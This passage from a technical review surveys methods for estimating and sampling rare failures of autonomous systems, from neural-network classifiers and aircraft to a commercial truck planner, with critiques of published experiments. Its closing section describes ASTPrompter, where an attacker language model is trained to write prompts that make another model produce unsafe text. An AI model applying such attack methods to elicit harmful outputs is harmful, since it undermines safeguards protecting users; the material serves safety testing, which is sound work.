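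No camera produces noise like this, so the failure probability is best understood as the share of nearby images that the network misclassifies. Searching for the most likely failure is also pointless, because every failure has the same density under a uniform distribution.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a problem with known answers. A small network with six inputs predicts whether two cars will collide, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 statements about it have counterexamples and the other 328 have none. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172 and none to the others. Monte Carlo sampling with 10 billion draws missed the 8 rarest and took about 3 minutes per statement, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. Splitting used 10,000 samples per level, but each copy made 1,000 moves, so each new level took 10 million evaluations of the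 network, which narrowed the difference in time.

For image classifiers, the estimates agreed with Monte Carlo sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. The largest network had about 2 million parameters and labelled small colour photographs. Memory limited splitting to 300 samples a level, with up to 2,000 moves each, so each new level took up to 600,000 evaluations. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that comes to 2.4 million evaluations, with an error of 39 percent at best. Monte Carlo sampling would have a smaller error with the same number. At 1 in a billion, splitting needs only twice as many evaluations for an error of about 52 percent, while Monte Carlo sampling with that many would almost certainly find no failures.

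The method also showed that a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, became more robust to changes of up to 0.2. However, its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

As Webb and colleagues point out, these probabilities measure how likely random noise is to cause a failure, not whether a deliberate attacker could cause one. Suppose, for example, that a classifier adds up 784 pixels with equal weights and changes its label when the sum rises by half the maximum that ε allows. An attacker can change the label by brightening every pixel by ε/2. Random noise has only about a 10⁻¹⁴¹ chance of changing it, because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel. In the training experiment, Webb and colleagues treated anything below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero, so this easily fooled classifier would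 count as perfectly robust by that standard.

### Replacing the thresholds with a slope

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage k, the samples follow a distribution proportional to

p(x) · exp(−β_k r⁺(x)), where r⁺ is the robustness, or zero for a failure.

The first β is zero, which gives p(x), and the distribution approaches the failure distribution as β grows. Unlike a hard level, the penalty has a slope, so the gradient of the robustness can move the copies toward failure while the gradient of log p(x) pulls them back toward probable disturbances.

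Each stage again contributes one factor to the failure probability, but the factor now comes from the samples on both sides of the step. If β increases by Δ, it is

(average of exp(−Δr⁺/2) over the old samples) / (average of exp(Δr⁺/2) over the new samples).

This technique, bridge sampling, is accurate when the two sets of samples overlap. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage to reshape the samples so that they resemble a standard normal distribution. The estimate is the product of all the factors and the share of the final samples that fail.

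They compared the methods with equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. The errors below are the square roots of their published mean-square errors over ten trials.

| Test | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
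| Racing driver A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The mountain car is a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Formal verification had proved that one neural controller always achieves the required score from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller sometimes failed. Splitting did worse than Monte Carlo sampling here, even though only two quantities were random. The failures lie in a thin, twisted region where splitting's copies can hardly move.

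For the rockets, the disturbance was 100 numbers describing gusts of wind, and a landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad counted as a failure. Both designs failed more often than the target of once in 100,000 landings. Rocket 2 failed about ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures were more alike.

The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 for A and 899 for B, but A was about 2.6 times as likely to score below 150. That ratio is uncertain because 2 million Monte Carlo runs for each driver produced only about 50 failures for A and 19 for B. The racing simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a surrogate model. Without the flow, their method was hardly better than splitting on this task and worse on Rocket 2.

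Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, since their networks and driving tasks were far simpler than current ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the levels of subset simulation with adaptive proposals to handle several failure regions at once. López and Azarbahram apply splitting to wireless networks, where a failure is a delay that stays above a limit for five seconds. The same computing budget allowed 4,167 Monte Carlo runs, which could not give a non-zero estimate below 1 in 4,167, whereas splitting could. They also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model trained on simulated delays and got similar estimates. But they aimed for only 20 successes at each of four levels, so by their own formula the error could be about 45 percent.

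### A proposal under which every run fails

In López and Azarbahram's version, the simulator saves a run's state when the run first crosses a level, then continues from that state several times with fresh randomness. The usefulness of these continuations depends on v(s), the probability of failing from the saved state s. If the tester knew v(s) for every state, levels would be unnecessary.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove this for a simulator in which the current state and disturbance fully determine the next state. The ideal proposal draws each disturbance with probability

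q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Multiply these probabilities over a whole run, and each v cancels against the next. Only the first and last remain, and the last is 1 because the run ends in failure. The result is the probability of the run under p, divided by P, which is exactly the failure distribution.

Suppose a drone crashes if a strong gust hits it in any of the last three seconds before landing, and each second has a 1 percent chance of a gust. The ideal proposal produces a gust in the first second with probability 34 percent. If none comes, the probability rises to 50 percent in the next second, and if there is still none, to 100 percent in the last. Every run crashes, and the first gust is about equally likely to come in each of the three seconds, as in real crashes. A proposal that ignores the state must use fixed gust probabilities, so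 it would produce either some harmless runs or too many early gusts.

Dynamic programming calculates v by working backward. The value of v is 1 in every failure state and 0 in every safe final state. Elsewhere it is the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by p(x | s). Corso and colleagues did this for a car turning left across traffic. They reduced each car's position, speed, lane and turn signal to 900 combinations, which makes 810,000 states for two cars but about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. For five cars, they therefore paired the tested car with each of the other four, solved the problem for each pair separately, and trained a neural network to combine the four answers.

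With two cars, 16.7 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8 percent for Monte Carlo sampling and 0.9 percent for the cross-entropy method. With five cars, the figures were 22.2, 0.11 and 0.27 percent. Drawing every disturbance equally often led to collisions in 5.0 percent of runs with two cars and 3.3 percent with five, but those collisions were far less probable.

The approximation still falls well short of the ideal, under which every run fails unless its starting position makes a collision impossible. Corso and colleagues also invented the disturbance probabilities because they lacked driving data, and they left estimating the failure probability to future work.

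A table of states is impractical for most systems. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) instead train a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. They also argue that earlier Markov chain methods, including neural bridge sampling, generally need domain knowledge or gradients to work in more than a few dimensions.

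The network starts as a copy of p(x | s). In each round, it generates new runs, and each new run may replace an old one. The chance of replacement depends on the ratio of their importance weights, computed with a smoothed failure condition so that near misses count a little. The network then learns to make the current set of runs more probable. The final estimate uses all the generated runs and their weights.

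The table shows the average size of the error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Random numbers per run | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

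The "true" probabilities are estimates from 10 million Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives an uncertainty of 7 percent, so the test can't distinguish an error of 6 percent from no error. In the F-16 simulation, the network learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Each of these systems fails often enough for Monte Carlo sampling to check the estimated probability, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when the failure probability is one in a billion.

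### Stable estimates that are wrong

The pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way, and its ten estimates were on average 54 percent too low. Their spread between trials was only 5 percentage points, so a tester who saw only those estimates would have trusted them. The state-dependent proposal has a single peak in each state, but it found failures on both sides because it pushes the pendulum whichever way it already leans.

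Splitting can also settle on less probable failures if the robustness score is misleading. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* gives an example with two standard normal disturbances, in which the system fails when the first reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. Failures of the first kind are about 110 times as common. But as the first disturbance grows, the score falls slowly until just before failure, while as the second grows, it falls steeply at the start and slowly later.

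About half of the survivors at the first level are on the way to the common failure, but by the second level only about one sample in 1,000 is. With the paper's 500 samples per level, most runs have no samples left on that path and give an estimate of about 3 in 10 million, when the true probability is 32 in a million. Scoring the same system by the plain distances, 4 minus the first disturbance and 5 minus the second, would avoid the problem. Both scores give the same failure set, so a tester can't judge a score only by checking that it reaches zero in the right places.

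The best score is v(s), the probability of failing from state s. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found that the variance was close to the ideal with this score, while a simple linear score gave biased results. But a tester who knew v(s) could use the ideal proposal and wouldn't need splitting.

Even with a fair score, a run can lose whole regions by chance. In another example from the *Geometry* paper, the system has four equally likely failure regions, and only 9 of 50 runs found all four. The paper warns that this may lead to underestimates. I don't think it does here, because the regions are mirror images, so survivors in each have the same chance of passing the next level. The estimate can be right even when the list of failures is incomplete, but it is wrong when a lost region would have contributed more than its share at later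 levels.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) studied a system with two channels leading to the rare event. In most runs, all the copies that reached the event had used the same channel, and a few runs contributed much of the average estimate. In one run, all 20 final copies descended from only two of the original samples. Counting these ancestors takes almost no computation, and a low count is a good reason to repeat the search with more samples. A high count is less informative, because the samples may all have missed the same region.

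Some failures have no near misses. If software crashes on one input but works correctly on its neighbours, the robustness score does not indicate the crash until the search happens to hit that input. Splitting is then no better than Monte Carlo sampling, and it can be worse if the score draws the samples elsewhere.

### What an empty search proves

If the failure probability is P, then N independent draws from p(x) produce no failures with probability (1 − P)^N, or about e^(−PN). That falls to 5 percent when PN is about 3, so if no failures are seen, P is below 3/N at 95 percent confidence. This rule of three gives the limit of about 1 in 670 for the truck's 2,000 runs. The rule holds for any failure set, however many pieces it has, as long as p(x) is correct.

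In Webb and colleagues' first experiment, Monte Carlo sampling wrongly classed eight statements as having no counterexample. Finding no failures in 10 billion draws still supported a valid upper limit of 3 in 10 billion on each statement's probability of failure.

A splitting run that finds no failures does not support a comparable limit on the failure probability. Webb and colleagues stop the search and return zero when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum. They point out that the final estimate would certainly have been below that minimum. This guarantee applies only to the estimate, and the true failure probability can be much higher.

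For example, suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 disturbances, all in a region where its robustness otherwise looks highest. A first batch of 1,000 draws has a 90 percent chance of missing these failures. If it does, the search discards that region. If the score then keeps improving elsewhere without reaching zero, the search passes 109 levels and estimates a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A tester who doesn't trust the score can rely only on the first batch, which supports an upper bound of 3 in 1,000.

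Importance sampling has the same problem when the proposal gives too little probability to part of the failure set. As a precaution, DNV draws half the runs from the ordinary operating distribution. N runs without a failure then put P below 6/N at 95 percent confidence, so a limit of one in a billion would take 6 billion runs without a failure, compared with 3 billion under plain sampling.

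## A commercial truck: sampling many likely failures instead of one

The 2,000 Monte Carlo runs produced no collisions, so the truck's engineers had nothing to repair. A search for the most likely failure would give them only one collision to study, while a random sample from the failure distribution would also show them other kinds of failure. If one kind makes up 5 percent of all failures, a hundred independent draws have a 99.4 percent chance of including it.

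### Following the simulator's gradient

The copies in multilevel splitting move at random, and random moves rarely help when the disturbance has hundreds of dimensions. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) instead uses the gradient of the simulation, through a sampler called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler gives the current disturbance a random momentum and moves it in many small steps, while the gradient of the log density changes the momentum along the way. It then accepts or rejects the end point in a way that preserves the distribution.

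Like neural bridge sampling, the method replaces the hard edge of the failure set with a gradual penalty. The sampler's log density is

log p(x) − Δ(x)²/(2ε),

where Δ(x) is the distance to failure, or zero for a failure. A small ε keeps the samples close to true failures, but makes the edge steep and hard to sample. In the earlier example of a standard normal disturbance and a system that fails at 4 or above, 57 percent of the samples are failures when ε is 0.01, and 15 percent when it is 0.1.

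For a pendulum balanced by a neural network, 98 percent of the gradient-based samples were failures, compared with 0.3 percent of the Monte Carlo samples. The gradient-based samples also covered far more of the disturbance space, which Delecki and colleagues count as an advantage. But the 30 or so Monte Carlo failures are the standard for comparison, because they are true draws from the failure distribution. Their mean log-likelihood was −18.4, compared with −24.7 for the gradient-based samples.

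The pendulum can fall either way, and the gradient-based samples had a mean of −17.4 for falls to one side and −28.1 for falls to the other. About two-thirds of them must therefore be falls to the less likely side. If the same two means hold for the Monte Carlo failures, only about a tenth of those were. The gradient-based sampler ran ten chains, and a chain that starts on one side tends to stay there, so the starting points probably determined how common each kind of fall appeared.

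*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) also repairs the system. It samples disturbances with density proportional to p(x)·exp(J(x)), where J is the cost of the resulting run, so a less probable failure can be sampled as often as a more probable one if its cost is high enough. The algorithm alternates between sampling high-cost disturbances for the current design and sampling designs that do well against them, because a repaired design fails in new ways.

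Dawson and Fan tried this on drone formations, search robots and power grids, among other systems. For the drones and the grids, two simpler methods produced designs that withstood every failure those methods had predicted, but 100,000 random tests showed a long tail of further failures. The samples from Dawson and Fan's method predicted the worst cases accurately.

Dawson and Fan's method needs a known p(x), which they acknowledge as a notable limitation. In their grid model, each transmission line has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, although a real storm can bring down several lines at once. Their method can also run without gradients, but it then usually converges more slowly. Delecki and colleagues' method requires gradients, so testers can't use it on software they can only treat as a black box.

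### Training a diffusion model on near misses

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by removing noise. During training, the programmer repeatedly adds a little random noise to each example until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Such models can represent distributions with many separate peaks, but they need examples to learn from, which a tester looking for rare failures doesn't have.

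Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, start with near misses and lower the threshold in rounds:

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), run the simulator on each and record the robustness.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce a disturbance when given a robustness value.
3. Set the threshold at the robustness that the least safe fraction of the latest runs reached, usually the lowest 30 to 50 percent.
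4. Ask the model for disturbances with robustness values between zero and the threshold, and run the simulator on them.
5. Add the results to the data, lower the threshold, and retrain the model on the least safe runs so far. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches zero.

The method uses the generative model p(x) only in step 1. After that, the disturbances stay plausible only to the extent that the network has learned what plausible ones look like. The cross-entropy search without weights drifted deeper and deeper into the failure set. Requesting a particular robustness limits that drift here, but it also favours failures at the edge of the set. In the one-dimensional example, the only disturbance with robustness zero is 4, while the average failure is at 4.23. The method also doesn't estimate the failure probability.

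Delecki and colleagues judged the samples by two measures, coverage and density, which require a set of true failures from Monte Carlo sampling. Both measures use a ball around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of balls that a generated failure falls into, divided by five. Low coverage means the method misses some failures, and low density means it produces atypical ones. A perfect sampler would score about 1 on density and, if there were as many generated failures as true ones, about 0.97 on coverage.

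The two hardest of the five test problems were a lunar lander with 400 random numbers per run and an F-16's ground avoidance system with 1,200. Each method had 100,000 runs.

| System | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
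| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures most often, but they came near only 3 percent of the true failures, a clear case of mode collapse. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting 1,000 true failures for this comparison took 2 billion Monte Carlo runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

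*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting conditions. A self-driving car crosses a junction while another car arrives from one of four directions, and the disturbance is the error in the self-driving car's perception of the other car.

| Second car from | Failure probability | Runs that fail, diffusion | Runs that fail, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
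|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In the south scenario, failures were about 150,000 times as common in the diffusion model's samples as in Monte Carlo sampling, but in the north scenario they were only 6 times as common. The failure rate is a poor measure on its own, because in the north scenario the cross-entropy method's samples failed more often than the diffusion model's but covered about half as much of the true failures. In the west scenario, even the diffusion model had no sample near 57 percent of the true failures.

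Wang and colleagues call the generated failures realistic only in the sense that they resemble failures that occur in the simulator. The researchers chose the sensor noise to give a reasonable failure rate. If the noise is in the same units as the road, its standard deviation is about 65 lane widths, which would leave the car with almost no useful sensor data.

### A car cuts in front of the truck

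Warner and colleagues (July 2026) tested the planner of Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Torc supported the work, and three of its staff are co-authors. Torc aims to commercialise autonomous long-haul trucks in the United States in 2027, according to its announcement *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research*.

In the simulated scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane on a highway, and random noise shifts the position at which the truck perceives it. The noise is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation grows with distance:

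- along the road: 1 + 0.02 × the distance ahead;
- across the road: 0.2 + 0.00625 × the sideways distance.

If these are in metres, the error in the measured position of a car 50 metres ahead has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road. These are the largest errors that an acceptable sensor may make, so Warner and colleagues argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets the requirement as it is in the simulation.

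That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. Suppose the planner averages 25 readings. If their errors are independent and have the specified spread, the average will be too high by more than one standard deviation of a single reading about 3 times in 10 million. If a second sensor has half that spread but its error stays the same for all 25 readings, its average will exceed the same limit 2.3 percent of the time. The sensor with the smaller spread could therefore be far more dangerous.

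Earlier studies mostly tested simple driving models. One of these, the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead, crashed in 40 percent of Monte Carlo runs in Warner and colleagues' tests. Torc's planner never did. Warner and colleagues then trained adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method on 1,000 runs each and evaluated both:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Mean log-likelihood of the collisions | Computing cost per collision |
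|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods found many more collisions than Monte Carlo sampling would. The diffusion method found only nine, but that is about 20 times as many as Monte Carlo sampling would produce at the highest collision rate consistent with its runs. Computing for all three methods cost about $70, including training but not tuning.

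Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, so it is surprising that its collisions were far less likely than those from the diffusion method. The log-likelihoods differed by 1,379, which is a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in density.

The noise from adaptive stress testing must have been larger, because differences in run length can't explain the gap in log-likelihood. Warner and colleagues summed the log-likelihood only until the collision, so an early collision tends to score better. But they report that the diffusion method's failures are about as likely as the Monte Carlo runs, which they counted to the end, and a run that stops at a collision can't last longer than a complete one. For runs of equal length, the gap is what we would see if about 920 individual errors were two standard deviations instead of one.

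### Why the search for likely failures found unlikely ones

The agent's reward was log p for the noise at each step. A collision added nothing, and a run without one cost

5,000 + 1,000 × the smallest distance to the other car.

As with the bonus in the aircraft tests, this penalty doesn't change which of two failures ranks higher. But the agent here learns a partly random policy, and training improves its average reward over many runs. Suppose a harmless run misses by 2 metres, for a penalty of 7,000. Noise like the diffusion method's, which causes a collision 3 percent of the time, would earn an average reward of about −8,300. The noise the agent settled on averages about −3,200. Noise like the diffusion method's is more likely, but it would have to cause a collision in about 75 percent of runs before it earned a higher average reward.

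The tuning runs show the same trade-off. When Warner and colleagues reduced the fixed part of the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000, the collision rate fell from 96 to 72 percent and the mean log-likelihood rose from −5,360 to −2,124. The collision rate did not fall steadily, since a penalty of 5,000 gave a rate of only 55 percent, with a mean log-likelihood of −3,951. With 300 training runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

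Limited training probably contributed too. To cause a collision, the noise has to shift the car's perceived position to the left, but the agent first shifted it to the right for no benefit. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the agent's attempt to maximise log-probability and reward. However, the noise model peaks at zero, so any unnecessary shift lowers the log-probability. A simpler explanation is that the agent had not finished learning.

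The agent also had little to gain from finding other kinds of failure once it had one that worked almost every time. Warner and colleagues describe this mode collapse as the method's main weakness. They also tested the trained agent with the cut-in distance 5 metres shorter or longer, and all 200 runs ended in collisions. They take this as evidence that the failure generalises, but noise strong enough to cause a crash in almost any cut-in would give the same result.

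The diffusion method had too little training. Its 1,000 training runs came in two batches of 500, and it kept the least safe 30 percent. Delecki and colleagues had used 50,000 to 100,000 runs. If each threshold keeps 30 percent of runs, reaching a failure probability of 1 in 670 takes between five and six thresholds, and the truck's failure probability may be much lower. The model had probably moved only slightly from ordinary noise, which would explain both its low collision rate and its high likelihoods. So the comparison doesn't show how likely its failures would be if it caused collisions as often as adaptive stress testing did.

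### Nine collisions

Warner and colleagues classify four of the diffusion method's nine collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attribute the other five to the planner. Weighting by likelihood therefore doesn't remove collisions that no planner could prevent at the last moment.

An earlier reaction might have prevented some of the four crashes. If the truck is closing on the car at speed v with a gap g, it needs a deceleration of v²/(2g) to avoid contact. This grows without bound as the gap shrinks, so a truck that brakes too late will also need more than the limit of 7 shortly before impact. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision, but the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds much earlier, at 2.24 seconds before the collision.

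Nine failures are also too few to show what kinds exist, since a kind that makes up a tenth of all failures has a 39 percent chance of not appearing among them. Ten more runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it, and an engineer could learn from those as well.

### Grouping the failures

Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to find what failures have in common. Each failure is a long list of position errors, one pair for each time step. The first principal component is the pattern of errors along which the failures differ most, the second is the pattern along which they differ most once the first is removed, and so on. The team sorted the components into three groups with a standard clustering method and converted each group back into a sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences in the simulator, the truck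 crashed in every scenario they tried.

They did this for 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, not for those from the diffusion method. The groups may therefore reflect the behavior of one trained agent as much as the weaknesses of the truck.

The method can also point to the wrong cause. The earlier system with 100 standard normal variables fails when the first is at least 4. Among its failures, the first variable has a standard deviation of about 0.22, while the other 99 each keep a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis would therefore rank the first variable last, even though it alone determines whether the system fails. Warner and colleagues found that errors along the road varied more than errors across it and concluded that they matter more to the outcome. The result could equally mean that a collision requires a particular error across the road but can happen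 with many different errors along it.

Replaying the eigenfailures doesn't settle this, because the conversion adds the average failure back in. In the 100-variable example, the average alone causes a failure, whatever the components contain. A better test would replay the average by itself to see whether the components add anything.

Principal components are more useful when failures fall into well-separated groups, because the largest differences are then between the groups. Delecki and colleagues' diffusion samples for a pendulum split clearly into two clusters along the first component, one for steady pushes in each direction.

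### Tilting toward failure

The agent's penalty and Dawson and Fan's exp(J) both trade likelihood for danger. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (July 2026) studies this trade in a general form. Choose a score S(x) that is higher for more dangerous disturbances, and sample from

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βS(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability one and β sets the strength. This is exponential tilting. Among all distributions with the same average score, the tilted one is closest to p(x) in KL divergence.

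In the one-dimensional example, let the score be x − 4. The tilted distribution is then a bell curve of width 1 centred at β, so increasing β produces more failures but makes them less likely under p(x). With β = 4 it is the proposal from the first section, and half the draws fail. With β = 10 almost every draw fails, but the density of a typical draw under p(x) is about 10¹⁸ times lower than that of the most likely failure.

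DiffTilt trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the system's responses. A second network learns to predict robustness, and its gradient steers each denoising step toward failure. The method then runs one of the generated candidates in the simulator and uses the result to improve the score.

One reason to tilt inputs and responses together is that some failures from the first section need two unlikely conditions at once. Here these are a rare input and a rare response to it, and their probabilities multiply. A sampler that chooses only the input can't produce failures more often than the worst input does. If that input leads to failure 10 percent of the time, at least 90 percent of the runs will be harmless. Tilting both can in principle make nearly every sample a failure.

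This advantage exists only if something other than the input makes the response vary. When x includes everything random, as it did for the truck's noise or the simulated drivers, x determines the response, and a search over x can reach both rare conditions. The paper proves that, for a deterministic system, tilting the pair is equivalent to tilting the input. Its benchmark systems are deterministic, so its experiments don't test the argument that the two rarities multiply.

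The paper's first assumption about the score also contains an inequality that is almost certainly reversed. As printed, it requires the highest score among harmless runs to be greater than the highest score among failures, but the surrounding text says that failures should score higher. Under the printed version, strong tilting would concentrate on harmless runs, the opposite of what the method is for.

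The main theorem doesn't depend on this assumption. It requires only that, for every threshold, a failure is at least as likely as a harmless run to score above it. Tilting then never lowers the share of failures. A later corollary, which says that the share approaches 100 percent, has a similar slip. It compares the lowest score among failures with the lowest score among harmless runs, but it should use the highest score among harmless runs. Suppose half the failures score 1 and half score 10, while half the harmless runs score 0 and half score 10. The printed conditions hold, but strong tilting keeps only the runs that score 10, so the share of failures is the same as before tilting.

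### What the benchmarks measured

The paper compares DiffTilt with FReaK, a falsifier that approximates the system with a linear model. The first two systems in the table come from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. For the third, a "failure" means driving a tractor and trailer to a goal. Each method had ten attempts at every requirement or scenario.

| System | FReaK | DiffTilt, 500 training examples | DiffTilt, 4,000 training examples |
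|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 100 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Line of five cars | 60 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Tractor and trailer | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

For three of the transmission requirements, DiffTilt never found a violation. Two of them concern gear changes, where many inputs give exactly the same robustness, so the score has no useful gradient. On one of the harder five-car requirements, DiffTilt needed about 18 simulator runs, compared with 110 for FReaK. On the tractor, DiffTilt used a cost summed over the whole drive, while FReaK could use only the robustness of the formal requirement, so the difference in their results isn't due to tilting alone.

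The published run counts also seem to leave out the simulations that produced the training examples. FReaK needed about 350 runs on average to break all six five-car requirements once, so 4,000 extra runs would outweigh DiffTilt's savings unless a tester had many more requirements to check. For five of the sixteen ARCH-COMP requirements, DiffTilt succeeded after fewer than 16 runs on average. Its first 16 runs came from the untilted model, so it must have found many of these failures before any tilting.

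The diffusion model learned from randomly sampled inputs, and the paper stresses that the model doesn't have to match the real system. This is reasonable for falsification because the simulator checks every failure. But a disturbance that is likely under this model is likely only in random testing, so testers can't use the method to tell which failures to expect on the road unless they train the model on real operating conditions.

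DiffTilt also doesn't estimate the probability of failure. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) does so by steering many samples at once and giving each a weight that corrects for the steering. During sampling, the method copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones. As with other importance sampling, bad steering leaves the estimate correct on average but can make it too variable to use. On a climate model, the method estimated the probability of extreme heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest 9 to 1,413 times faster than Monte Carlo sampling, for events with probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

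Subedi and colleagues estimate the probability that the diffusion model assigns to the event. If the model learned from too few extreme summers, the method will precisely reproduce the model's error.

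## Language model prompts: failures that ordinary text could trigger

Testers of trucks and aircraft have to build a generative model before they can say how likely a disturbance is, but testers of chatbots can use an existing language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here the disturbance x is a prompt, and p(x) is the probability that a language model gives it. The system under test fails when a judge, usually another language model, marks its output as harmful or wrong.

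Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and not the next. The failure probability is therefore the sum, over all prompts, of the prompt's probability p(x) times the chance of a failing reply. A prompt that always fails contributes as much as one that is a hundred times more common and fails once in a hundred attempts.

### Perplexity

Most work on prompts measures likelihood by perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens,

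perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · log p(x) ).

Suppose the three tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the prompt is their product, 0.001. Its perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been one of 10 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity divides the log-probability of a prompt by its number of tokens, n, so the prompt with the lowest perplexity need not be the most probable one. Four tokens with a probability of 1/100 each have a perplexity of 100. Adding twelve tokens with a probability of 1/2 each lowers the perplexity to about 5 but makes the prompt 4,096 times less probable.

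Ranking by p(x) itself has a different fault, which is that short prompts nearly always rank first. It also treats every wording as a separate prompt. If people can phrase one request in a million ways, each with probability 10⁻¹², the request is a thousand times as common as one with a single wording of probability 10⁻⁹. Yet that single wording ranks above every wording of the more common request because it is a thousand times as probable as any one of them, like the high, narrow peak in the section on structures.

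### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, apply adaptive stress testing to text. Their system under test, the defender, is a language model that hasn't been through the later training that produces an assistant, so it simply continues whatever text it receives. A second language model, the attacker, learns to write text that leads the defender to continue in an unsafe way. Its reward is

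α · U(reply) + ζ · U(prompt and reply together) + γ · log p(prompt | conversation so far) / n,

where U is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and p comes from the defender. The second term catches exchanges whose two halves are harmless separately. The third is the log perplexity with its sign reversed.

The original stress-testing reward ranks failures by likelihood alone, whereas in this one a higher unsafety score can make up for lower likelihood. If the first two terms each range from 0 to 1, then with γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiment, going from fully safe to fully unsafe offsets making every token about 3,000 times less likely.

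Training goes like this:

1. Take the opening of a Reddit conversation that Llama Guard rates as probably safe.
2. Have the attacker write two continuations and the defender reply to each.
3. Compute the reward for both exchanges and label the better one as preferred.
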